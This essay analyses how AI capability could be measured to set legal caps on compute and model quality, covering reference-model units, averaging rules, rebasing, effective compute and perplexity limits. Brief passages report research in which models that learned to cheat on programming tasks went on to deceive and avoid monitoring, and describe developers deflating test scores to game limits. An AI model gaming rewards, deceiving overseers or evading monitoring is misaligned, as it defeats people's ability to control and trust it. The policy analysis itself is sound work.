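*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets far larger than usual. It compared spending a budget on one long run with splitting it among several shorter runs. Splitting helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks such as software repair, where the model changes files and builds on its earlier work. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets and solved harder tasks with them. Testing a newer system with a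 small budget could therefore give it too low a rating.

Answers on all these benchmarks can be scored, so the results are weak evidence about open-ended work. But some dangerous tasks are easy to check. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked, and can keep trying if nobody notices the failures. Many weak runs can probably replace a strong one better in cyberattacks than in long-term planning, so a cap on the number of weak copies would be more useful against cyberattacks than one might expect from the FrontierMath results.

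### Repairing the rating

The simplest fix is to count only tasks that the reference model can do, for instance those it completes in at least half of its attempts. With that threshold, a better success rate can raise a system's rating by no more than a factor of two, and the rest of the rating reflects speed. The rating is always finite and needs few test runs. But it leaves out abilities that the reference model lacks, so two systems could have the same rating even though only one can find unknown flaws in widely used software.

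The loss may be smaller than it seems, because ability on familiar tasks predicts much of the ability on hard ones. Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from easy and medium programming problems and used it to predict results on hard ones. Newer models had a success rate of about 25%, above the predicted 18%, but most of the progress was as predicted. This method works only while scores on the easier problems still differ between models. Once every new system solves all of them, those scores no longer help predict what else a system can do.

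A second approach keeps the hard tasks and measures the compute needed to reach a fixed success rate. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a similar measure, the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. One attempt by the reference model in the example takes 1.8 × 10^17 operations, so if the probability of success is p = 0.01, each accepted task takes an average of 1.8 × 10^19 operations. Reaching a 50% chance of success takes 69 attempts, or 1.2 × 10^19 operations. If the reference model never succeeds, testers can still report a lower bound, such as "more than 45 times the compute".

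This measure still has no finite value at p = 0, and it depends on who checks the attempts. Sixty-nine attempts give an even chance of getting a task accepted only if something identifies the correct attempt, so the authority would have to freeze a selection method along with the reference model. Like the rating, a cost figure leaves out how long the work takes.

Neither repair limits a system that can do what no number of reference copies could. Limiting such a system requires a separate ceiling on model quality. The law could cap each operator's output in reference units and also forbid, or license separately, any system that reliably completes certain tasks the reference model never completes. A system with an undefined rating would then fall under the ceiling instead of making the cap impossible to calculate. A later section covers actual proposals for such ceilings, which use measures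 like training compute or benchmark scores.

A quality ceiling doesn't limit how many permitted systems an operator may run, so it can't replace the output cap. It is also hard to apply to a model, because quality depends on the inference budget. GPT-5 would score below a ceiling of 40% on FrontierMath in a single run, but above it with 32 runs and a reliable way to pick the right answers. Testers would have to set the ceiling for a stated budget, preferably the largest that the operator could devote to one problem. For an operator with 10^18 FLOP/s, testing at that budget could take as much compute per task as 20,000 ordinary test tasks.

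## Combining tasks into one rating and replacing an old reference model

A newer system rarely beats the reference model by the same factor on every task. It might need a tenth of the reference model's compute to write software but just as much to plan a project. The operator gets a single compute allowance, so the authority has to combine the results from the task basket (the fixed set of test tasks) into one number.

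Suppose the basket contains two kinds of task, A and B. On 10^15 FLOP/s, the reference model completes 20 tasks of either kind an hour. On the same hardware, a newer system completes 200 A tasks or 20 B tasks an hour, so its efficiency ratio is 10 on A and 1 on B. The arithmetic mean of these ratios is 5.5, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 3.2. The harmonic mean averages the compute needed per task (0.1 and 1 times the reference model's) and takes the reciprocal, which gives 1.8. The authority could also use the maximum, 10.

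A cap of 1,000 reference units is worth 10^18 FLOP/s on the reference model. Dividing that by the combined ratio gives the newer system's allowance:

| Rule | Combined ratio | Compute allowance, in FLOP/s | Units delivered on A tasks only | Units delivered on equal numbers of A and B | Units delivered on B tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 1,000 | 182 | 100 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.5 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 1,818 | 331 | 182 |
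| Geometric mean | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 3,162 | 575 | 316 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 5.5 × 10^17 | 5,500 | 1,000 | 550 |

The harmonic mean is exact for an operator that completes equal numbers of A and B tasks, and the maximum is exact for one that does only A tasks. The arithmetic mean fits an operator that spends equal compute on each kind of task, and so completes ten A tasks for every B task. The geometric mean fits one that completes about 3.2 A tasks for every B task.

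Testers could choose a rule without noticing. If they give each system 20 tasks of each kind, the reference model takes two hours and the newer system takes 1.1, a ratio of 1.8. If they instead give each system one hour on each kind of task, the newer system completes 220 tasks and the reference model 40, a ratio of 5.5. Both procedures measure accepted tasks per hour, so the law would have to fix the proportions of the tasks as well as the tasks themselves.

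### The same dispute in computer benchmarking

Computer engineers have argued about these averages since the 1980s. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit, has published suites of test programs for processors for 37 years. The latest version, released in May, has 52 benchmarks, up from 43 (SPEC, 2026).

SPEC's throughput score is close to a rating in reference units. A tester runs several copies of a program at once, multiplies the number of copies by the time one copy took on a reference machine, and divides by the time the tested system took. In an example from SPEC, the reference machine took 638 seconds to run a program that plays the board game Othello. Another computer ran four copies in 295 seconds, for a ratio of 8.65. The overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios for all the programs in a suite.

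The classic argument for the geometric mean is Fleming and Wallace's *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986). It recommends this average for results divided by those of a reference machine, because the comparison then stays the same whichever machine is the reference. Other averages of ratios can give contradictory results. In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) compared computers on two programs. The first computer took 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and the second took 10 and 100. With the first as the reference, the second is a tenth as fast on one program and ten times as fast on the other, an arithmetic mean of 5.05. With the second as the reference, the first also averages 5.05, so each computer appears to be about five times as fast as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

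Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". The first computer takes 1,001 seconds to finish both programs and the second takes 110, so they are hardly equal. Smith considers the time needed to do a given amount of work the ultimate measure of performance. In an example from Fleming and Wallace that Smith recalculated, the processor with the best geometric mean has the longest weighted running time.

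Smith's remedy is to add up the running times first and then compare the totals with the reference machine's. This also means that comparisons between systems don't depend on the reference machine, as long as the programs and their proportions stay the same. The ratio of total running times equals the harmonic mean of the separate speedups, weighted by the time each case originally took, as *Accelerate Bench* (2026) shows for AI agents that speed up software.

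The choice of mean is still disputed. Nematallah (2026) argues in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* that the harmonic mean suits programs that run one after another, when only the total time matters. The programs in a benchmark suite are independent, and their running times are a poor guide to their importance. On one server, one SPEC program takes 503 seconds and another takes 113, but the first isn't 4.5 times as important. Nematallah therefore prefers the geometric mean for such suites, because a 10% gain on any program raises it equally.

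The choice of mean can also depend on whether there is a fixed reference. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast AI-written bug fixes run, notes that related studies often use the harmonic mean to compare programs with a fixed expert solution. It instead uses the geometric mean because none of the fixes it compares serves as a reference for the others.

A compute cap has a fixed reference, and compute spent on one task isn't available for another, so Smith's argument is stronger when an operator's work resembles the basket. The total should count compute instead of time, and lawmakers would have to justify the task proportions by what operators do.

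### Limiting an operator that can specialise

The harmonic mean works badly if the operator can choose its tasks. In the two-task example, the mean cannot exceed 2, however efficient the system becomes on A. If the efficiency ratio on A rose to 1,000, the operator would still have an allowance of about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. It could then deliver some 500,000 units under a cap of 1,000 by doing only A tasks. *Accelerate Bench* gives a similar example, in which speedups of 0.75 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of only 1.5.

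The maximum prevents this, but it is harsh on everyone else. An operator with equal numbers of A and B tasks would deliver only 182 of its 1,000 units. The maximum is also sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system's true efficiency ratio is 3 on each of 20 tasks and each measurement has a typical error of 20%. The highest of the 20 results would average about 4.1, so measurement error alone would cut the allowance by more than a quarter.

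One unusual task can also dominate the result. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, examined SPEC results going back to 1995 and found such a case in libquantum, one of 12 integer programs in the 2006 suite. Compilers could optimise a loop in libquantum, and its scores ran into the thousands, while scores on another program, astar, stayed below 50. SPEC dropped libquantum from the 2017 suite.

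In a suite of 12 programs, a hundredfold gain on one raises the harmonic mean by 9%, the geometric mean by 47%, the arithmetic mean more than ninefold and the maximum a hundredfold. The maximum is far too strict if the gain comes from a trick that works only in the test, and the harmonic mean is far too lenient if the gain comes from an ability the operator can use at scale.

A reasonable compromise would divide the basket into a few broad groups, such as software engineering and scientific research. Within each group, testers would add up the compute for a fixed mix of tasks. The authority would base the allowance on the group with the highest efficiency ratio. An operator could still specialise within a group, but efficiency ratios should differ less there, and no single task would set the limit. The groups should match the harms that legislators want to prevent.

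### Why a capability score is not a throughput

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, is another way to combine tasks. It rates models on a single scale of general capability and can compare models that have no tests in common.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

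score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4.5 has 2.09. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4.5 about 16%.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. If one model was tested on both school mathematics and research mathematics, its scores help to show how much harder the second test is. Epoch AI can then compare a model tested only on the first with a model tested only on the second. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They excluded models with fewer than four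 scores because the method needs enough overlap between benchmarks.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Capability scores also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. These task lengths were not used in the fit.

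A single rating still hides specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. An output cap based on a single rating therefore has the same weakness as one that averages over A and B.

The more basic problem is that a capability score doesn't measure how much work a system does. Ho and colleagues state that their model leaves out speed and price entirely. In the table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5 scores 150.00 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.93. These scores would be the same even if one model needed ten times as much compute per task as the other. Ho and colleagues had to add data on compute to estimate efficiency, and they did so only for training. They estimated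 that the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the results for different model families ranged from no change to a 50-fold fall.

Ratios between scores have no meaning either, whereas a rating in reference units is a ratio by definition. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a ratio of 1.15. Subtracting 100 from every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave the fit to the data unchanged but raise the ratio to 1.67.

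Tadepalli's model of AI research separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform. In this model, runaway progress requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. An index score measures capability, so it suits a ceiling on model quality better than a cap on output.

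An authority could still use the index to help build its basket. The estimated difficulties show which benchmarks can distinguish the systems now in use, and the logistic curve gives a rough idea of how long those benchmarks will remain useful.

### When the tasks become too easy or too hard

A frozen reference model falls further behind the best systems each year. If the best systems keep gaining 0.55 units a year on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and each benchmark has a slope of 3, then on a benchmark where the reference model scores 50%, the best systems would score 84% after one year and 99% after three. On a new benchmark where the best systems score 50%, the reference model would score 16% after one year and less than 1% after three.

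The old tasks still produce finite ratings, but they measure efficiency only on work that has become simple. A small distilled model might do that work with very little compute and fail at anything harder, so its rating would be too high for the work its operator wants to do. A large system that is wasteful on simple tasks but excellent at hard ones would be rated too low, and its allowance would be too large.

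New tasks would correct this, but the reference model can't do most of them. If the authority admits only tasks that the reference model completes at least half the time, then after a year a benchmark designed for the best systems is already too hard to qualify. Progress can also be more abrupt than the smooth curve implies, as it was from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra on the hardest FrontierMath problems.

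The software around a benchmark ages too. SPEC's first reference machine was the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer from 1978. In *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?*, Henning (2021) ran SPEC's original 1989 benchmark programs on a new processor. One core rated about 17,826 VAX units, so a limit of 1,000 units would have permitted about an eighteenth of one core. Henning had to repair the old code before it would run properly, for example by resolving name clashes and correcting arguments that led to wrong answers. He called the result an estimate because SPEC hadn't approved the changes.

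SPEC can keep using a retired reference machine because it has recorded how long each program took. An AI authority could store the reference model's results in the same way. But whenever it added a task, it would have to run the model again on the original chips and software. If those chips failed and it moved the model to new ones, the unit would change unless the authority measured the difference.

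### Linking a new reference model to the old one

The authority will eventually have to rebase the scale, which means replacing the reference model or the basket and linking the new scale to the old one. The simplest method is to run both reference models on tasks that both can do. If one copy of the new model produces eight times the output of one copy of the old one, a cap of 1,000 old units becomes 125 new units. If the measurement is exact, every operator is still allowed to do as much work as before.

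When SPEC replaced its 2017 suite with its 2026 suite, the two overlapped for a time. Starting three months after the announcement, SPEC required anyone who submitted a 2017 result to submit a 2026 result as well. After six months it stopped accepting 2017 results, and it now lists the old suite as retired in November 2026. SPEC offers no formula for converting results between the suites. It expects some correlation, but says it will be "far from perfect" because the programs, data and rules all differ.

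Wang and colleagues linked the suites anyway. For each of three transitions between 1995 and 2017, they took the machines with scores on both the old and new suites and used the geometric mean of the score ratios as a multiplier. In tests on machines left out of the calculation, the multiplier accounted for 70% to 83% of the variation in the new scores. A statistical model that also used the old score and hardware details did slightly better in two of the three transitions. Only two programs, the gcc compiler and the Perl interpreter, appeared in all four suites.

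This is accurate enough for a history of computing. For a legal limit, an error in the link changes every operator's allowance, and the next link starts from the wrong value. Random errors partly cancel, so the typical total error (on a logarithmic scale) grows with the square root of the number of links. Errors in the same direction multiply:

| Number of links | Typical total error if each link is off by a factor of 1.1 at random | Total error if each link is off by a factor of 1.1 in the same direction |
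|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10× | 1.10× |
| 5 | 1.24× | 1.61× |
| 10 | 1.35× | 2.59× |

The errors could quite plausibly all go in the same direction. Testers can compare the two reference models only on tasks that the old one can do, and a newer model's advantage may be larger on harder tasks, as Meng and colleagues found for success rates in competitive programming. If each link understates the new model's output by a factor of 1.1, ten links would raise the limit to 2.6 times the intended level. All operators would gain from this, so they would have little reason to complain.

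The averaging rule can add an error even when every measurement is perfect. Suppose the second reference model needs a tenth of the first one's compute on A tasks and the same amount on B tasks. The third needs the same compute as the second on A tasks and a tenth as much on B tasks. The third is therefore ten times as efficient as the first on both.

| Rule | First to second | Second to third | Links multiplied | Direct comparison of first and third |
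|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30 | 10 |
| Geometric mean of ratios | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmonic mean of ratios | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Total compute for a fixed mix | 1.8 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |

If all three models run at the same FLOP/s, 1,000 units of the first equal 100 units of the third. An authority that took a new harmonic mean of ratios at each step would get about 300, three times the correct number. The geometric mean avoids this error because, as Nematallah notes, a given percentage gain has the same effect on it whichever task it occurs on and whenever it occurs. Smith's method also avoids it, because the proportions of the tasks stay fixed when the reference model changes. With several groups of tasks, the authority should link each group separately and apply the maximum only at the end. None of these rules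 guarantees consistency if the tasks change.

Epoch AI avoids chains by refitting its whole index whenever new results arrive. This uses all the data, but Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. The discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described a rough plan to hold the scores of the two anchor models fixed, though Epoch AI now leaves open whether it will revisit them. Small revisions do little harm in research, but under a legal cap, an operator that complied last year could learn that it had exceeded the limit after all. Old ratings would therefore need to stay final even if the authority refitted the scale for future tests.

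The authority could avoid some errors by keeping every past reference model in working order and comparing each new one directly with the first for as long as they share enough tasks. It could also run a dozen other systems on both the old and new baskets to see whether they all give roughly the same link.

How often to rebase is a harder choice, because rebasing more often requires more links but leaves more overlap between consecutive reference models. Under the same assumptions as before, two reference models one year apart would score about 30% and 70% on a benchmark midway in difficulty between them. Three years apart, they would score 8% and 92%, and few tasks would test both models well. At that rate of progress, rebasing every year or two is probably about right.

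An overlap test can't link tasks that the old reference model never completes, because they have no value in old units. When these tasks enter the basket, the authority has to decide how much of them to permit. It could apply the link from the shared tasks, which would let an operator limited to 125 new units do the new tasks as fast as 125 copies of the new reference model. For dangerous tasks, it would be safer to rely on the separate ceiling on model quality until legislators deliberately set a limit.

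## Other limits based on capability: effective compute, benchmark indices and pretraining loss

A cap on output needs a separate ceiling on model quality, because some systems can do things that no number of reference copies could. Companies, regulators and researchers have already put forward several limits based on capability. They differ in what they restrict and in what they measure:

| Scheme | What depends on it | Unit |
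|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | When a developer runs safety tests | Training FLOP, adjusted for better methods |
| EU reference-model test | How thoroughly a developer must assess a new model | Benchmark scores compared with an earlier model's |
| Perplexity limit | Which models a developer may train | Average error in predicting text |
| Capability-index limit | Which models may help with AI research | Score on an index of benchmarks |

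### Effective compute

Effective compute is the number of operations used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP and its methods need a third as much compute as a baseline method, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The multiplier of 3 is the training equivalent of an efficiency ratio.

AI companies adopted the idea in their safety frameworks, which set out when they will test a model and what precautions they will take. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, collected the early definitions. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in technique, and estimated it from measures of capability such as the model's error on a test set. OpenAI promised to run its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled,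 but didn't define the term. Both companies used the measure to trigger tests, not to forbid anything, and both have since rewritten their frameworks.

Larsen mainly objects that the multiplier depends on the benchmark. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought) does better on many tasks but doesn't predict text any better. The same improvement can therefore count as a large gain or as none. Anthropic gave an example of a metric in its definition but didn't specify which techniques belonged to the baseline or how to count improvements that affect only some metrics.

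The multiplier also depends on the scale of the model. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to C^−α under the old method and C^−β under the new one, where C is training compute and β is 20% larger than α. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^1.2, so the multiplier grows as C^0.2. A multiplier of 5 at 10^22 FLOP becomes 20 at 10^25 FLOP. If the old method stops improving at some scale, the multiplier can become extremely large. Larsen gives the example of the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformers used in today's language models. This could count as a millionfold gain at very large scale, even if the real difference in ability were small. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds*, has raised similar difficulties.

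A conversion factor depends on the task basket in the same way, but scale is less of a problem for reference units because testers run both the reference model and the new system. They don't have to estimate how an obsolete method would have performed with a thousand times more compute than it was ever given.

Larsen would rather drop the adjustment and state the triggers as benchmark scores. For example, a developer might run its thorough tests after every 5% gain on a simple, cheap benchmark. This is clearer but no harder to game, because a developer that makes its model do badly on the benchmark would lower the model's effective compute as well as its score.

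### The European reference-model test

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a company that signs it treat a new model as similarly safe to, or safer than, an older "safe reference model" if three conditions hold for the risk in question. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk.

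The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out, or have gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know the model well, as it would if it had built it. A new model that passes gets a lighter assessment, which can, for example, omit independent outside evaluators. One that fails has to go through the full process.

This is probably the closest legal precedent for a frozen reference model, but the benchmark comparison only gives a yes or no. It has no unit, so it can't show that one system does fifteen times as much work as another. It also doesn't account for speed or compute.

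### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed an industry-wide ceiling. Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

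loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

The loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower for better models. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04 and its perplexity is e^1.04 = 2.8. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tests its models on its internal code. Most public text may be in the training data, but the company knows that this code "is not out there", as a speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5* put it. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main results. The last two columns below are derived from the losses.

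| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki bases his case on the view that most AI techniques merely harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. If surprising new abilities appear mainly when prediction improves, a drop in loss can be a sign of them even if nobody has thought to test for them. He also expects loss to remain a valid measure no matter how much of the research AI systems take over.

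*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, under which developers would commit not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki wants the milestone to be concrete, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) quotes his statement in an MIT Technology Review interview that "We must establish a stopping point."

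A loss limit has an advantage over a ceiling on training compute because better pretraining methods don't weaken it. A developer with a more efficient method reaches the same limit with fewer operations. Loss also takes little compute to measure, and it doesn't depend on the inference budget because chain of thought leaves perplexity unchanged. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

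### How fast is the loss falling?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's data two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

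The difference matters a lot for a limit. A developer whose best model has a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months at the new rate, but in almost three years at the old one.

The acceleration may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the acceleration was ordinary progress by human researchers that arrived late and all at once. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the leading explanation, and I think the timing makes it plausible.

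Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the graph corrects for this. The loss of Anthropic's models seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though METR finds the change less clear than in OpenAI's data.

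Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index starts rising faster when OpenAI's loss starts falling faster. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesised that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Such improvements could raise benchmark scores even if the loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models may have relied on them to different degrees at different times. If the hypothesis is right, loss and benchmark scores measure partly different things, and a limit on one would only loosely limit the other.

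### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an "excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

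The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. This stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and carry out long tasks. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
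|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points. That is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's public index, which has a similar scale.

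A loss limit can even forbid a model while permitting more capable ones. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit of 0.90, slightly below GPT-4's loss, it would have permitted GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but forbidden GPT-4.5, which is less capable than o1 or o3 by Anthropic's index. Mowshowitz makes the related point that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress in between came from other sources.

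Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a loss limit would slow progress in open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other material. If it carries over to the leading developers, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, particularly since developers under a cap would put much more effort into everything except pretraining.

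Kaplan lists this shift of effort as another drawback. Developers who can't improve pretraining will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained for reward may learn to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive and avoid monitoring in other situations. So a loss limit could slow overall progress but make the remaining progress riskier.

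Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. Anthropic prefers to combine measures of general capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's essays don't mention this idea.

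### One scale for several developers

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Only the slopes of the two curves can be roughly compared.

Different tokenizers make this worse. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. The first divides the passage into 100 tokens, so its average loss is 0.90. The second divides it into 130 tokens, so its average loss is 0.69, which is within Pachocki's range for transformative abilities. A limit of 0.70 would require the second model's developer to stop, but not the first's.

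Testers can fix this problem by dividing the total loss by the passage's length in characters instead of tokens. Both models then get the same score.

A shared test text would help too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could assemble one fairly easily. The text would have to stay secret, because a developer that knew it could train its model to predict it badly.

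But equal losses on a shared text wouldn't guarantee equal ability. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that the relationship between a model's loss on one dataset and its loss on other datasets and tasks depends mainly on the pretraining data and tokenizer, and much less on model size. Two developers with different data could therefore have the same loss on the shared text and rather different results elsewhere. The harmonised number would still be useful for following one developer's progress over time, which Mowshowitz thinks matters most at first.

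### Gaming and unused algorithmic progress

Larsen, Lifland and Westover examined a simple version of the proposal, in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down.

One of their worries is that developers could game the measure. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that at once, but they might miss a milder version. If a model with a loss of 0.76 gave a probability of one in a million to one correct token in every 200, its measured loss would rise to about 0.83, which by OpenAI's numbers is almost halfway back to GPT-4's loss.

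To catch this, auditors would have to examine the training code and data. They could also give the model extra training to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden (elicitation). Even then, some cases would remain unclear, because a developer might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or to use an unusual tokenizer, and either could affect perplexity. The reference-unit scheme has the same weakness, since an operator whose system does badly in the test gets a larger compute allowance.

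The other worry is about algorithmic progress that developers make but don't use. A limit on loss doesn't stop anyone from looking for better pretraining methods. Those methods would accumulate, and a competitor could steal them. If developers later dropped the limit, or one of them broke it, progress could jump to near where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and note that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one. They say it does net harm only if the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They propose restricting research on pretraining algorithms as well, which sounds much harder to enforce than a test of perplexity.

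They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that more reinforcement learning alone could produce an AI that does AI research better than any human. That AI could then find ways to build smarter systems without breaking the limit, so a lasting slowdown would need other measures too. They still favour the limit, provided that some reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki didn't name one.

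### Limits on the models that do AI research

*How to pace the US frontier*, a list of proposals from the AI Futures Project, uses a capability index in two ways.

The government could also use a capability index to adjust other limits, instead of making the index itself a limit. It would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on serving outside customers, perhaps 70%, and another share, perhaps 25%, on safety research whose code and results they publish. Only the remainder could go to making models more capable. Officials would track progress with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and raise or lower the shares in response. A measurement error would then lead to a poor adjustment, which the government could correct later, rather than to an accusation that a company broke the law.

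The stricter use is to limit which models may work on AI research. Companies could develop and sell a model above the threshold, but couldn't use it to build the next one. The group prefers to set the limit by age instead of a score, so that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do this work. It describes an index threshold as a more complicated alternative.

Epoch AI's published scores show one reason to base a limit on a model's age rather than its benchmark score. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scores 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. o3-pro, released six months earlier, scores 148.8, with a range of 146.9 to 153.7. A threshold of 151 would fall within both ranges, and within those of GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so an authority couldn't confidently say which of these five models were above it.

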